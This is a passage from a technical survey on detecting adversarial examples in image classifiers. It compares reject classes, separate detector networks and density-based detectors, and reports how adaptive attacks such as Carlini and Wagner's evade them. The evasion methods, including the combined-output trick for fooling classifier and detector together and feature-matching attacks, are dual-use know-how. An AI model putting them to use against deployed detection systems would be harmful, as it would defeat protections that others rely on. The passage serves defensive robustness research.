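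Grosse and colleagues computed these attacks on the new network itself, but FGSM was a weak test. It only pushes an image away from its correct label, and moving the image into the reject class achieves that as well as moving it into another digit's class. JSMA targeted an ordinary wrong class and succeeded more often.

The results also depended on which attack supplied the training examples. A reject class trained on JSMA examples caught 77% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.1 and over 99% at ε = 0.6. One trained on FGSM examples caught only 9.63% of JSMA examples, and the network mislabelled the rest. Grosse and colleagues noticed that training on JSMA examples made the network reject more clean digits. They suggested that FGSM examples lie in a separate half-space from the data, while JSMA examples lie between the classes. If so, the network could reject FGSM examples by learning one flat boundary,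 but that boundary would do little to help it reject examples that lie between the classes.

On a dataset of Android malware, the reject class did not stop JSMA, but it raised the average number of features the attack had to change from 2.3 to 5.8.

### A separate detector network

In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network to distinguish clean images from adversarial ones. This detector takes the image as input, so it learns its own features instead of using φ(x). It was over 99% accurate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

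The detector's accuracy depended heavily on the size of the perturbation. After training on CIFAR-10 images with FGSM perturbations of ε = 0.03, it caught 99.97% of attacks of that size and all attacks at 0.1 and 0.3, but only 0.3% at 0.01. This is a serious weakness because attackers prefer small perturbations that still change the label. The detector also failed on JSMA examples when trained only on FGSM examples, and vice versa, but training on a mixture worked for both.

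Gong and colleagues then perturbed the adversarial images a second time to try to fool the detector, but it still caught all of them. They took this as evidence of robustness. However, they used the same kind of fast gradient attack and aimed it only at the detector, whereas a stronger attacker would optimise against the classifier and the detector together. When they perturbed clean images in the same way, the detector flagged nearly all of them. Gong and colleagues saw no problem in this because their aim was to block adversarial images, but an attacker could use such perturbations to cause false alarms in a system where rejecting an input does harm.

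### A reject probability that grows with the perturbation

Grosse and colleagues gave every adversarial example the same label, however small the perturbation. In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017), Hosseini, Chen and colleagues worried that a classifier trained to reject every perturbed image would also reject clean test images that differ slightly from the training data. They added a reject class called NULL and trained the network to give it a higher probability for larger perturbations.

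They first train the network for one pass over the clean data, then attack validation images by changing one pixel at a time until the label changes. They record how many pixels each image needed. If 30% of the images changed label before 5% of their pixels were changed, the NULL probability p for a 5% perturbation is 0.3.

The main training takes 200 passes. Each step uses either a clean image or an adversarial version with a random number of changed pixels, with equal probability. The attack that generates the adversarial versions raises the probabilities of the ordinary wrong classes and aims for a NULL probability of zero, so it searches for images that the network would fail to reject. It also uses the network's current weights, whereas Grosse and colleagues generated their training attacks only once, from the original network.

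For clean images, the target probability of the correct label is q, slightly below 1, and the other classes share the rest. For an adversarial image, the targets are:

- q(1 − p) for the correct label
- (1 − q)(1 − p)/(K − 1) for each other ordinary class
- p for NULL

On MNIST, Hosseini and colleagues chose q = 0.9. With p = 0.5, the target is 0.45 for the correct digit, about 0.006 for each of the other digits, and 0.5 for NULL. NULL has the largest target once p exceeds q/(1 + q), which is about 0.47. Below that value, the network should still predict the correct digit.

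They tested the method against two attackers who could not see the network's weights. The "blind" attacker had only a small dataset (150 labelled digits or 250 labelled traffic signs), trained a substitute network on it and transferred adversarial examples from that network. The black-box attacker could also query the target network. On MNIST, no adversarial example transferred. On the traffic signs, the success rate was near zero for attacks that changed a few pixels and below 10% for attacks with an L∞ limit. The network usually gave the original label after a small change and NULL after a large one, so the successful attacks mostly made medium-sized changes. The method hardly affected accuracy on clean images, which was 99.46% on MNIST (99.35% for an ordinary network) and 97.37% on the traffic signs (97.77% for an ordinary network).

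These are good results against attackers with little data, but Hosseini and colleagues ran no test with full access to the network.

### Attacks on the reject class itself

Carlini and Wagner retrained Grosse's and Gong's defences on examples from their own attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen wrong label. Against attacks made without knowledge of the defence, Grosse's reject class detected 98.5% of examples on MNIST and Gong's detector 98%, but on CIFAR-10 a 70% detection rate came with a 40% false positive rate.

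Carlini and Wagner attacked Grosse's retrained MNIST network directly and succeeded every time. The mean L2 distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26, about 10%. They did not need to modify the attack, because it already raises the logit of the chosen wrong class until it exceeds all others, including the reject logit.

Gong's detector is a separate network, so Carlini and Wagner first had to combine it with the classifier. They built a function with K + 1 outputs, the first K of which are the classifier's logits. If D(x) is the detector's score, positive when it flags the image, the last output is

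(D(x) + 1) · maxₖ zₖ(x)

The last output exceeds the largest logit exactly when the detector flags the image, as long as that logit is positive. For example, if the largest logit is 10, the last output is 12 when D(x) is 0.2 and 8 when D(x) is −0.2. Carlini and Wagner wanted a mostly linear function because their attack works badly when the loss varies by orders of magnitude. The attack succeeded on every image again, with a mean distortion of 2.31. On CIFAR-10, neither defence increased the distortion by as much as 5%.

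An attacker with limited knowledge, who trained a substitute model on half of the training set, could also fool Grosse's defence. The attack succeeded 98% of the time against both the defended network and an unprotected one, with a mean distortion of 5.3 for the defended network and 5.1 for the unprotected one. Hosseini's attackers had far less data, so their failure on MNIST doesn't show that the NULL label would stop an attacker with more.

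Carlini and Wagner also tested a detector by Metzen and colleagues that takes the classifier's inner layers as input. It caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples, but only 81% of examples from the stronger attack, with a false positive rate of 28%. With full access, they evaded it by raising the mean distortion on CIFAR-10 from 0.169 to 0.227, which is still too little for a person to notice. They judged detector networks the least effective of the defences they tested. On MNIST, even a kernel density detector took larger changes to evade. They explain that if adversarial examples can fool one network, it makes sense that they can fool both a classifier and a detector.

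### Can noise or unrelated images cover the empty regions?

A defender could avoid depending on particular attacks by filling the reject class with other images. Grosse and colleagues considered sampling everywhere outside the classes in input space, which would require no assumption about the attacker, but called this "practically infeasible". The last hidden layer has the same problem. If each of 512 units could only be high or low, there would be about 10¹⁵⁴ combinations, far too many for any training set to cover.

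The boundary of a trained reject class extends beyond its training examples, so the class does not need an example in every region. But the position of the boundary depends on where the network maps those examples, and nothing forces the network to spread random noise over all the empty regions. Noise is also easy to recognise. A CIFAR-10-sized image with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 typically has an L2 distance of at least 16 from any given photograph, while an attack limited to 8/255 per value moves a photograph by at most 1.74. The network can therefore learn to separate noise from photographs without learning anything about the region close to the photographs, where the adversarial examples are.

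Unrelated photographs are harder to tell from the training images, but the choice of photographs matters. *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018) trains a "dustbin" class on images from outside the task. It gives the example of a compact set of such images that lies around only one of the ordinary classes, and argues for a set spread evenly around all of them. It also suggests adding samples near the decision boundaries, where many attacks place their examples. *Towards Dependable Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs) with Out-distribution Learning* (2018) fills the dustbin class with unrelated natural images and with blends of two training images from different classes. The resulting network made fewer errors on adversarial examples because it labelled them correctly or rejected them, but the paper claims this only for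 black-box attacks.

*Better the Devil you Know* (2019) tested how well such training on one set of images works on another. It added a background class to a CIFAR-10 classifier, using 5,000 images from MNIST, ImageNet, the object photographs of VOC12 or a set of random photographs. Training on ImageNet or VOC12 also helped the classifier reject unmodified images from other datasets. The classifier was then attacked. Each attack started from an unrelated image and perturbed it until the classifier assigned it a chosen CIFAR-10 class. Training on part of a dataset made attacks that started from that dataset much less successful. An ordinary adversarial example starts from a photograph of one of the ten classes, so this result does not show that a background class would catch it.

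### Work from 2026

The method of Grosse and colleagues is still used outside image classification. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) applies a version of it to network intrusion detectors, which classify traffic as normal or as an attack. Retraining with a third label, "Adversarial", reduced the average attack success rate from 0.56 to 0.25 and raised average balanced accuracy on the robustness test set from 0.79 to 0.82. The gain varied between attacks and depended on the adversarial samples used in training, much as it did for Grosse and for Gong. Some errors also matter less than in image classification, because the third label stands for disguised attack traffic and confusing it with "Attack" still raises an alarm.

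*Learning to Verify* (2026) addresses the weakness that Carlini and Wagner exploited. It leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a separate verifier on images that fool the classifier, challenge the verifier's decision rule and resemble the target class in the network's internal activations. For each new image, the verifier computes a probability for the classifier's predicted class, and the system rejects the image if this probability is below that class's threshold. The score is learned from attacks, as in a trained reject class, but the final decision uses a threshold. Training against attacks on the verifier does not guarantee that it will catch different ones, and *Learning to Verify* calls for tests that attack each detector directly and include attacks absent from training.

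## Why would an adversarial example fall in a low-density region, and when does it not?

A density detector catches an adversarial example only if its representation lands where few training representations lie. Four assumptions support the expectation that it will:

1. An adversarial image lies off the data manifold, the thin region of input space near which natural images lie.
2. The network maps images from outside this region to sparse parts of feature space.
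3. The detector can estimate density well enough in a space with hundreds of dimensions.
4. The attacker cannot choose where φ(x′) lands.

Each assumption can fail on its own. For example, a network might give an unnatural image the same representation as a natural one, and a detector that uses only φ(x′) would then accept it.

### Do adversarial images leave the data manifold?

Feinman and colleagues start from the common belief that natural images occupy a low-dimensional manifold in the space of possible pixel values. They cite earlier work that changed an image's true label by moving it carefully along this manifold. An adversarial perturbation doesn't change the image's meaning, so they infer that it must push the image off the manifold.

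The inference isn't conclusive, because moving an input along the manifold can also preserve its meaning. For example, making the strokes of a handwritten 5 slightly bolder gives another natural 5. If the classifier mislabels the bolder digit, that digit is an adversarial example on the manifold. Feinman and colleagues present the claim as an assumption and don't try to prove it.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold, using images whose manifold they knew. They wrote a program that draws the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and shifts, shears, scales and rotates them. They then attacked a classifier trained on these letters. For each adversarial example, they searched for the nearest image that the program could have drawn in the same typeface. This was almost always the original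 image, so the distance to the manifold was about as long as the perturbation, which means the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They got the same result on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image by its 50 nearest neighbours.

These results support the first assumption, but random noise would give similar results. The images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If the manifold has ten dimensions near an image, a random perturbation has on average 10/784, or 1.3%, of its squared length along the manifold, so it moves the image off the manifold by more than 99% of its length. Nearly every small pixel change moves the image off the manifold, including harmless changes. A detector that rejected all such images would also reject slightly noisy photographs, so a useful detector needs a space in which adversarial perturbations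 differ from noise. Feinman and colleagues expect the last hidden layer to provide one, because deeper layers are thought to "unwrap" the manifold into a simpler shape.

Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on or close to the manifold. For each class, they trained a generative model that turns a short code into an image. They then changed the code, instead of the pixels, until the classifier made an error. The resulting image changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually required larger changes to the pixels. The generative models only approximate the manifold, so some of the examples may lie slightly off it. Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary generalisation errors. There is no particular reason to expect a detector designed to reject unnatural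 images to catch them.

### Where the representation goes during an attack

The most direct evidence for low density comes from a small experiment by Feinman and colleagues. They attacked an MNIST network with the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the fast gradient step many times with a small step size. After each step, they computed the kernel density of the representation under the original class and under the final, wrong class. For the few digits they plotted, the density under the original class fell and the density under the wrong class rose, and the two curves usually crossed at about the point where the label changed. They concluded that an adversarial example moves towards the wrong class's manifold but not onto it.

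If the space between two classes is sparse, an attack that stops as soon as the label changes may leave the representation there. Feinman and colleagues compared the density of each adversarial image with that of its original. On MNIST, the density was lower for 90.5% to 98.5% of the adversarial images, depending on the attack. On CIFAR-10, the range was 70.1% to 98.8%, although other experiments on CIFAR-10 found that attacks often raise the density. Even when the density is lower, the drop may be too small to cross the detection threshold.

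The plot contains a warning for the defender too. A detector that follows the predicted class switches to the rising curve once the label has changed, so further attack steps can make the example look more normal. In the two-dimensional example used earlier, suppose an attack starts from a class B image at (−3, −3) and moves its representation in the direction (1, 1), which raises the logit of class A fastest. The label changes at (0, 0). Beyond that point, the density under class A is:

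| Representation | Logit of A | Mean kernel value over A |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.29 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0.005 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 10⁻¹¹ |

The density rises slightly and then falls sharply, because the logit keeps growing after the representation has passed the training points. Whether a density detector detects this attack depends on where the attacker stops.

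Feinman and colleagues ran two versions of BIM, one that stopped when the label changed and one that continued for a fixed number of steps. On CIFAR-10, the version that stopped early lowered the density of 76.4% of examples, and the longer one lowered the density of 98.8%, as one would expect if the longer attack overshot the wrong class. On MNIST, the share fell from 98.0% to 90.5% with the longer attack, so running an attack for longer does not always make detection easier.

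*GeoDetect* (2026) reports evidence for the second assumption in vision-language models, which map images and text to vectors in a shared space. Here the image vector plays the role of φ(x). Adversarial images had more of their vector's energy in directions that clean images rarely use. The paper models the adversarial vector as

z′ = λ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z

where z is the clean vector, Σ describes the variation of clean vectors, and λ is a positive constant. In a direction with variance v, this multiplies the clean vector by λ/(v + λ). If λ is 1, a direction with variance 99 keeps 1% of its value, and one with variance 0.01 keeps 99%. The rarely used directions therefore make up a larger share of what remains. But the formula has no term for a target, so it doesn't describe an attacker who aims for the vector of another clean image.

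Compression in the network works against the second assumption. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to identify which of several groups of inputs had the largest sum. Each group was a class, and the hidden layer had fewer units than there were classes, so the directions for different classes had to overlap. With six classes and two hidden units, the perturbations from a gradient attack had a mean cosine similarity of 0.97 with those predicted from this overlap. With 90 classes and 30 units the similarity was 0.92, and for random perturbations it was zero. The attack changed the inputs of several classes so that their combined effect moved the hidden vector towards the wrong class, even though the correct group still had the largest sum. They did not measure density, but their results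 show how a representation can move towards the wrong class without the input acquiring that class's properties.

### Three positions relative to the wrong class

Feinman and colleagues divide off-manifold examples into three cases, according to where they lie relative to the data of the predicted class and the class boundary. The same two-dimensional example illustrates them:

- **Far from the wrong class's data.** A density test rejects a class B image that the attack has moved to (4, 4).
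- **Near the wrong class's data and far from the boundary.** An image at (0.5, 0.5) lies in the gap between A's three training points and has a density of 0.61. A clean image at (1, 0) would have a density of only 0.50, so no threshold can reject the first image and accept the second.
- **Near both the wrong class's data and the boundary.** An image at (0.1, 0.1) has a density of 0.62 and also passes.

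A density test is reliable only when the image is far from the wrong class's data. Feinman and colleagues therefore also use dropout, running the network 50 times with randomly chosen units switched off and measuring how much the output varies. This variation should be high near a class boundary, where small changes in the network can change the label, so it may reveal an example that the density test misses.

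An image that is near the wrong class's data but far from the boundary can pass both the density test and the dropout test. Feinman and colleagues illustrate this with a "pocket" in the wrong class's manifold, which they say makes detection very difficult. Their measurements confirm that the dropout test is weak far from the boundary. When BIM continued past the label change on CIFAR-10, only 4.0% of the examples had a higher dropout variation than their originals. Almost all of the BIM examples had a lower density than their originals, so the density test could still help, but an attacker could try to avoid that drop in density.

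### How accurate is a density estimate in hundreds of dimensions?

Density is hard to estimate in high dimensions because the data needed to fill the space grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, d. For a smooth density and the best bandwidth, the mean squared error of a kernel estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)), where n is the number of training points. Halving the error takes about 3 times as much data in 2 dimensions, 64 times as much in 20, and about 7 × 10³⁸ times as much in 512.

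Distances also become less informative. Suppose the 512 coordinates of each representation were independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The average distance from a typical image to 5,000 others would be about 32, and the distance to the nearest would be about 29. A detector would have to rely on this small difference.

The representations of real images probably vary in far fewer directions than the layer has units. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the CIFAR-10 photographs of one class have an intrinsic dimension of about 20. A smooth network can't increase this number, so the clean representations of a class should have an intrinsic dimension of about 20 or less, even in a layer with 512 units. Estimating a density over 20 dimensions is still difficult, but much easier than over 512.

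A detector doesn't need accurate densities, as long as adversarial images get lower scores than clean ones. Almost any estimator gives a low score to a point far from all the data. Errors matter for points near the data, where an estimator may not distinguish gaps between training examples that other natural images would fill from gaps that no natural image would fill. A better estimator might fix some of these errors, but it could not help the detector reject an adversarial example whose representation lies in a truly dense region.

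### Copying the representation of another image

An attacker who knows φ can aim for such a region directly. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, chose two natural images, a source and a guide, and searched for a slightly altered version of the source with a representation close to the guide's:

minimise ‖φ(x′) − φ(x_guide)‖² while no pixel value of x′ differs from the source by more than δ

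Here δ is a limit on the pixel change, on a scale from 0 to 255. They mostly used δ = 10, which was too small to leave any visible trace of the guide. The main experiment used over 20,000 pairs of images and fc7, the 4,096-unit last hidden layer of Caffenet, a network trained on ImageNet.

The attack reduced the average distance between the representations of the source and the guide to 32% of its original value with δ = 5, 12% with δ = 10, and 5% with δ = 25. The search did not use labels, but in a test with 100 pairs and δ = 10, the network gave 95% of the altered images the guide's label and none of them the source's label.

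Sabour and colleagues then asked whether the altered images had unusual representations. The altered image was often the guide's nearest neighbour and closer to it than other images of the guide's class were to their own nearest neighbours. In one test, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in 71% of cases. Only 8% of the altered images were closer to their source than the average distance between two images of the source's class.

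A nearest-neighbour detector uses almost the same distances as these. By the triangle inequality, if φ(x′) is within r of the guide's representation, its distance to any training image differs from the guide's by at most r. When r is small compared with the usual distance between neighbours, a detector that accepts the guide will usually accept the altered image too. Better density estimates don't help, because the guide is an ordinary photograph, in a region as dense as that around any other photograph of its kind.

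Sabour and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian model to 15 neighbours of each guide, compared the likelihood of the altered image with that of other natural neighbours, and concluded that the altered images were inliers. This test is less conclusive than the distances, because 15 points can vary along at most 14 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space. The small remaining difference from the guide could lie in a direction along which natural images vary little, and a Gaussian model fitted to the whole training set might detect it.

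Part of the experiment supports density detectors. For comparison, Sabour and colleagues ran an attack that sought only a wrong label. The same kind of Gaussian model, now centred on the nearest natural neighbour, described the resulting representations poorly. So on ImageNet, examples from a label-only attack could look like outliers, while examples from an attack on φ did not. Low density is therefore a by-product of how the attacker searches rather than a necessary property of adversarial images.

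The attack did not always work on low-resolution images or hand-drawn characters, and for some of these Sabour and colleagues had to allow such large changes that traces of the guide became visible. It also often failed on fc7 after they retrained Caffenet on a dataset of photographic styles. The difference between datasets may be due to the number of pixels the attacker can change. Caffenet has about 38 input values for every unit in fc7, while the MNIST network of Sotgiu and colleagues has about four for every unit in its last hidden layer. But Sabour and colleagues found no simple relation between the size of a layer and how closely they could match it.

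Training isn't the cause either, because the attack with δ = 10 also reduced the distance at fc7 to 12% in a Caffenet with random orthonormal weights. If the weakness comes partly from the architecture, more training data might not remove it.

### How small input changes move the representation

Melis and colleagues measured how far small changes to an image move its representation in the iCub's network. They changed each training image by an L2 distance of 10, once in a random direction and once adversarially. This is an average change of about 0.05 per value on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. The random changes moved the representation by 0.022 on average, and the adversarial changes moved it by 2.386, or 108 times as far. They conclude that the network violates the smoothness assumption that learning algorithms rely on, which is that similar inputs have similar representations.

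Moving the representation further can at first make an adversarial example easier to detect. Melis and colleagues distinguish "blind-spot" examples, whose representations are far from the training data, from "indistinguishable" examples, whose representations lie among those of another class. They suggest that small perturbations create blind-spot examples and larger ones gradually carry the representation into the wrong class. Sotgiu and colleagues saw the same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where their detectors rejected a larger share of images as small perturbations grew, but failed at larger sizes. Both groups attacked classifiers whose scores decrease away from the data, so raising the score of a wrong class draws the representation towards that class's training examples, an effect that raising an ordinary linear logit doesn't have.

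Linear algebra gives a condition under which an attacker can move φ(x) anywhere nearby. For a small perturbation δ,

φ(x + δ) ≈ φ(x) + Jδ

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the effect of each input value on each unit of the last hidden layer. If the rows of J are linearly independent (full row rank), every small feature shift Δ has a perturbation that produces it. The shortest one is

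δ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Δ, and its length is at most ‖Δ‖/σ_min

where σ_min is the smallest singular value of J, the factor by which J stretches inputs in its least sensitive feature direction. If σ_min is 20, a feature shift of length 10 needs an input change of at most 10/20 = 0.5. That is less than a third of the L2 length that a limit of 8/255 per value allows on CIFAR-10.

Suppose a network has three input values and two features, and J scales changes in the first input by 20 and in the second by 50, while the third has no effect. The feature shift (6, 8) has length 10, and the attacker can produce it with the input change (0.3, 0.16, 0), of length 0.34. The shift (10, 0) requires an input change of length 0.5, the most that any shift of length 10 needs. If the second factor were 0.1 instead of 50, the shift (6, 8) would require a change of 80 in the second input, far outside the range of pixel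 values. The argument therefore holds only if the smallest singular value of J is large enough.

The measurements of Melis and colleagues give a rough upper bound on the smallest singular value of φ's Jacobian. Random input changes of size 10 moved φ(x) by 0.022, a factor of 0.0022. With 49,152 inputs and 4,096 features, this corresponds to a root-mean-square singular value of about 0.0022 × √(49,152/4,096) = 0.0076, and the smallest singular value can't be larger than that. Adversarial changes of the same size moved φ(x) by 2.386, a factor of 0.24, which is about 31 times the root-mean-square value. Under the linear approximation, moving φ(x) by 2.386 in the least sensitive feature direction would need an input change of at least 313 instead of 10. So although a small input change can move φ(x) far in some directions, moving it as far in an arbitrary direction may take a much larger change.

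The approximation can fail in other ways:

- If a unit of the last hidden layer uses ReLU and its output is zero, a small input change usually has no effect on it. The corresponding row of J is zero, J doesn't have full row rank, and the attacker first has to make a change large enough to activate the unit.
- J changes as the image changes. Sabour and colleagues tried an attack that computed J once, at the source image, and used it for the whole search. It left at least 80% of the distance to the guide, far more than the attack that used the actual network.
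- The bound is for L2 length. It doesn't ensure that each pixel stays within an L∞ limit or within the valid range.

J changes as the input moves, but an attacker can reduce the resulting error by taking small steps and recomputing J after each one. If σ_min stayed at 20 or more along the whole path, a smooth network would allow a feature shift of 10 for a total input movement of at most 0.5. The poor result of the one-step linear attack therefore shows that the network is curved, but it doesn't protect the detector.

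Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary's curvature and how many directions an attacker can use on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on. The distance to the boundary grew slowly over 50 such directions, and in an ordinarily trained network the perturbations became noticeable only beyond the 50th. The boundary curved more strongly along these directions than along random ones. Since the logits are linear in φ(x), this curvature must come from φ, so the linear approximation is less reliable along the directions an attacker would use than along random ones.

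A density detector reduces φ(x′) to a single score, so the attacker only has to control this score and the label. This doesn't require setting all 512 features independently, which fifty directions couldn't do. The results of Paiton and colleagues suggest that an image has many different small perturbations that give it a wrong label, and the attacker can search these for one with a density the detector accepts.

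### How large is the region that a network assigns to a class?

Salvatore and colleagues offer a more general reason to doubt that adversarial examples can be confined to unusual places. They define a class's "perceptual manifold" as the set of all images to which the network gives that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random noise and change the pixels by gradient ascent until the probability passes 0.9. They then compute the participation ratio of the samples:

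(Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance in the j-th principal direction. Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2, while variances of 1 and 0.1 give 1.2.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the photographs of one class. On ImageNet, the figures were more than 130,000 and about 20. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the network's set fills so much of the input space that every image is close to every class. In their simplified model, the class region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space, and its squared distance from a random image includes the term (D − d)/6. With D = 3,072, this term falls from 510 at d = 10 to 2 at d = 3,060.

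The comparison exaggerates the difference between networks and people. Strictly speaking, the set of images to which the network assigns a probability above 0.9 has all 3,072 dimensions, because the probability stays above 0.9 after a small enough change to any pixel. The same is true of the images a person would call a cat, since nobody changes their mind over one slightly brighter pixel. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread across directions, and the two sets were sampled differently. The network's samples start as noise, which already varies equally in all directions, while the human samples are photographs that somebody collected. A ratio near 3,072 mainly shows that the network confidently labels images that are close to noise.

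That is still a failure, because people see only noise in these samples. A comparison of 18 CIFAR-10 networks also supports the claim. The networks that resisted attacks better had lower participation ratios, down to about 250, and random images lay further from their class regions. In the most robust networks, a few samples from the classes with the lowest ratios looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. This is a correlation, though, and the ratio and the distance may both reflect the same fact. If a robust network requires larger changes to turn noise into a confident "horse", the samples will be further from the noise and vary in fewer directions.

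Salvatore and colleagues did not compute the density of these samples in the last hidden layer, and a detector might reject most of them. But there is a limit to how far a detector can reduce the dimension of the set it accepts. In a smooth CIFAR-10 network with 512 features, the images that share one representation form a set with 3,072 − 512 = 2,560 dimensions wherever J has full row rank, and a detector that accepted only a single vector φ would still accept all the images that map to it. Having so many images with the same representation doesn't guarantee that any of them is close to a photograph of another class. On ImageNet, however, Sabour and colleagues could usually give a source image nearly the same representation as the guide image by changing each pixel value by at most 10 brightness levels.

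## How well do density detectors catch attacks that ignore them?

An attack that ignores the detector is the easiest kind to test it on. Feinman and colleagues ran this test in 2017 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They used FGSM, both versions of BIM, JSMA and an attack by Carlini and Wagner that changes as few pixels as possible. They attacked only images the network classified correctly, since an attacker has no reason to alter one it already gets wrong.

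### Kernel density with dropout

For each attack, they also made an equal number of noisy images with perturbations of the same size. For FGSM and BIM, they added Gaussian noise with the same average L2 norm. JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner attack push pixels to their lowest or highest value, so for these attacks they flipped the same number of randomly chosen pixels. On CIFAR-10, the noise reduced accuracy only from 82.6% to 79.2%, while every attack reduced it to about 7% or less.

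The previous section raised the worry that almost any pixel change moves an image off the data manifold. Comparison with the noisy images shows that low density isn't just a sign of changed pixels. In the last hidden layer, an adversarial image had a lower density than its noisy counterpart in 87% to 99% of cases on MNIST and 70% to 99% on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack.

The best-known results of this experiment are not for density alone. Feinman and colleagues fed the density and the dropout variation into a logistic regression, which weights the two numbers and turns them into a probability that the image is adversarial. They trained it on adversarial versions of the training images, made with the same attacks that they used in the test. Clean and noisy images together formed the class that the detector should accept. The AUROCs were:

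| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.6% | 72.2% | 89.0% |
| BIM, stopped when the label changed | 97.2% | 81.1% | 82.1% |
| BIM, fixed number of steps | 82.1% | 95.4% | 99.9% |
| JSMA | 98.1% | 91.5% | 91.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner, few pixels | 97.9% | 92.2% | 92.8% |
| All attacks together | 92.6% | 85.5% | 90.2% |

The paper shows only curves for density alone, and they lie below those of the combined detector. The table therefore overstates what density achieves by itself. The detector was also trained on every kind of attack.

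An AUROC can also make a detector seem better than it would be in use. If clean and adversarial scores were normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 92.6% would mean detecting about 66% of adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 5%, and an AUROC of 85.5% would mean detecting about 44%. Real scores may not be normal, so these conversions are only rough.

### A stronger attack on a more accurate network

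Carlini and Wagner tested kernel density without dropout, using their L2 attack. The detector caught the adversarial examples on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. For each CIFAR-10 test image, Carlini and Wagner found the closest adversarial example they could, and it had a higher density than the original image 80% of the time. Feinman and colleagues had used the few-pixel attack on the same dataset and found that 92.4% of adversarial examples had a lower density than the original.

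Both shares compare an adversarial image with its own original, which a detector doesn't have. The 80% figure still limits how well any threshold can work. If τ rejects 5% of the originals, an adversarial image with a higher density than its original can fall below τ only if the original does too, so the detector can catch at most 5% of all images this way. Even if it also catches all of the 20% whose density fell, its detection rate is at most 25%. Applying the same argument to every threshold gives a maximum AUROC of 0.68.

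Density was lower in 92.4% of pairs, but this does not guarantee that the detector does better than chance, because the drops may be small. The AUROC could still be as low as 0.43, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Feinman and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| What the attack minimises | Number of changed pixels (L0) | L2 distance |
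| Average L2 change on CIFAR-10 | 2.70 | about 0.17 |
| Network | 12 layers, trained with dropout | ResNet |
| Accuracy on clean images | 82.6% | 91.5% |
| Density higher than the original's | at most 7.6% | 80% |

The type of attack may explain part of the gap. The few-pixel attack's changes were about 16 times as large in L2 norm, if both papers scale pixels the same way, and large changes to single pixels may push the representation into lower-density regions. But the size of the change can't be the whole explanation. The version of BIM that stopped when the label changed made changes with an average L2 norm of 0.48 and lowered the density of 76.4% of images, while FGSM's changes averaged 2.74 and lowered it for 70.1%.

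The network may also matter, since a more accurate one could pack each class more tightly and draw adversarial images into the same clusters. The bandwidth σ may also have differed. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the detector is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier, which suits MNIST better than CIFAR-10. This could explain why their results differed between the datasets, but not why two groups disagreed about CIFAR-10.

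A later experiment by Lee and colleagues agreed more closely with Carlini and Wagner's results. They combined kernel density with the largest softmax probability instead of dropout, and tested this detector on an untargeted L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 58.7% with a DenseNet (95.2% accuracy) and 55.9% with a ResNet (93.7% accuracy), even though they had trained the detector on examples from the same attack. Poor results therefore occur with more than one network, and with untargeted as well as targeted attacks.

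Both experiments with poor results used an L2 attack and an accurate network, so it is still unclear whether the attack or the network was responsible. None of the three groups tested the L2 attack on the weaker network or the few-pixel attack on a stronger one.

The combined detectors are harder to compare because they also use dropout. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the dropout score alone detected 95% of their unaware examples on CIFAR-10 and 75% on MNIST, while density worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10. Dropout may therefore account for much of Feinman's 92.2% AUROC for the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. But it can't explain the lower densities in 92.4% of pairs, because that comparison used density alone.

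### Mahalanobis distance in one layer and in several

Lee and colleagues report much higher figures for the Mahalanobis distance, but their main results combine scores from the end of every block of the network, not just from the last hidden layer. For each attack, they trained a logistic regression to weight the layers, using 10% of the test images along with adversarial and noisy versions of them. They used the same images to choose how much to change each input before scoring it, and evaluated on the remaining 90%.

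They ran every test twice, tuning once on examples from the same attack as the test examples and once only on examples from FGSM. The table gives the AUROCs for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, first after tuning on the same attack and then after tuning on FGSM. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an earlier score computed from several layers, uses the distances from an input to its neighbours to estimate the number of directions in which the data around it vary.

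| Attack | Kernel density and softmax probability | LID | Mahalanobis, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| BIM | 96.8% / 3.1% | 99.7% / 94.6% | 99.8% / 99.5% |
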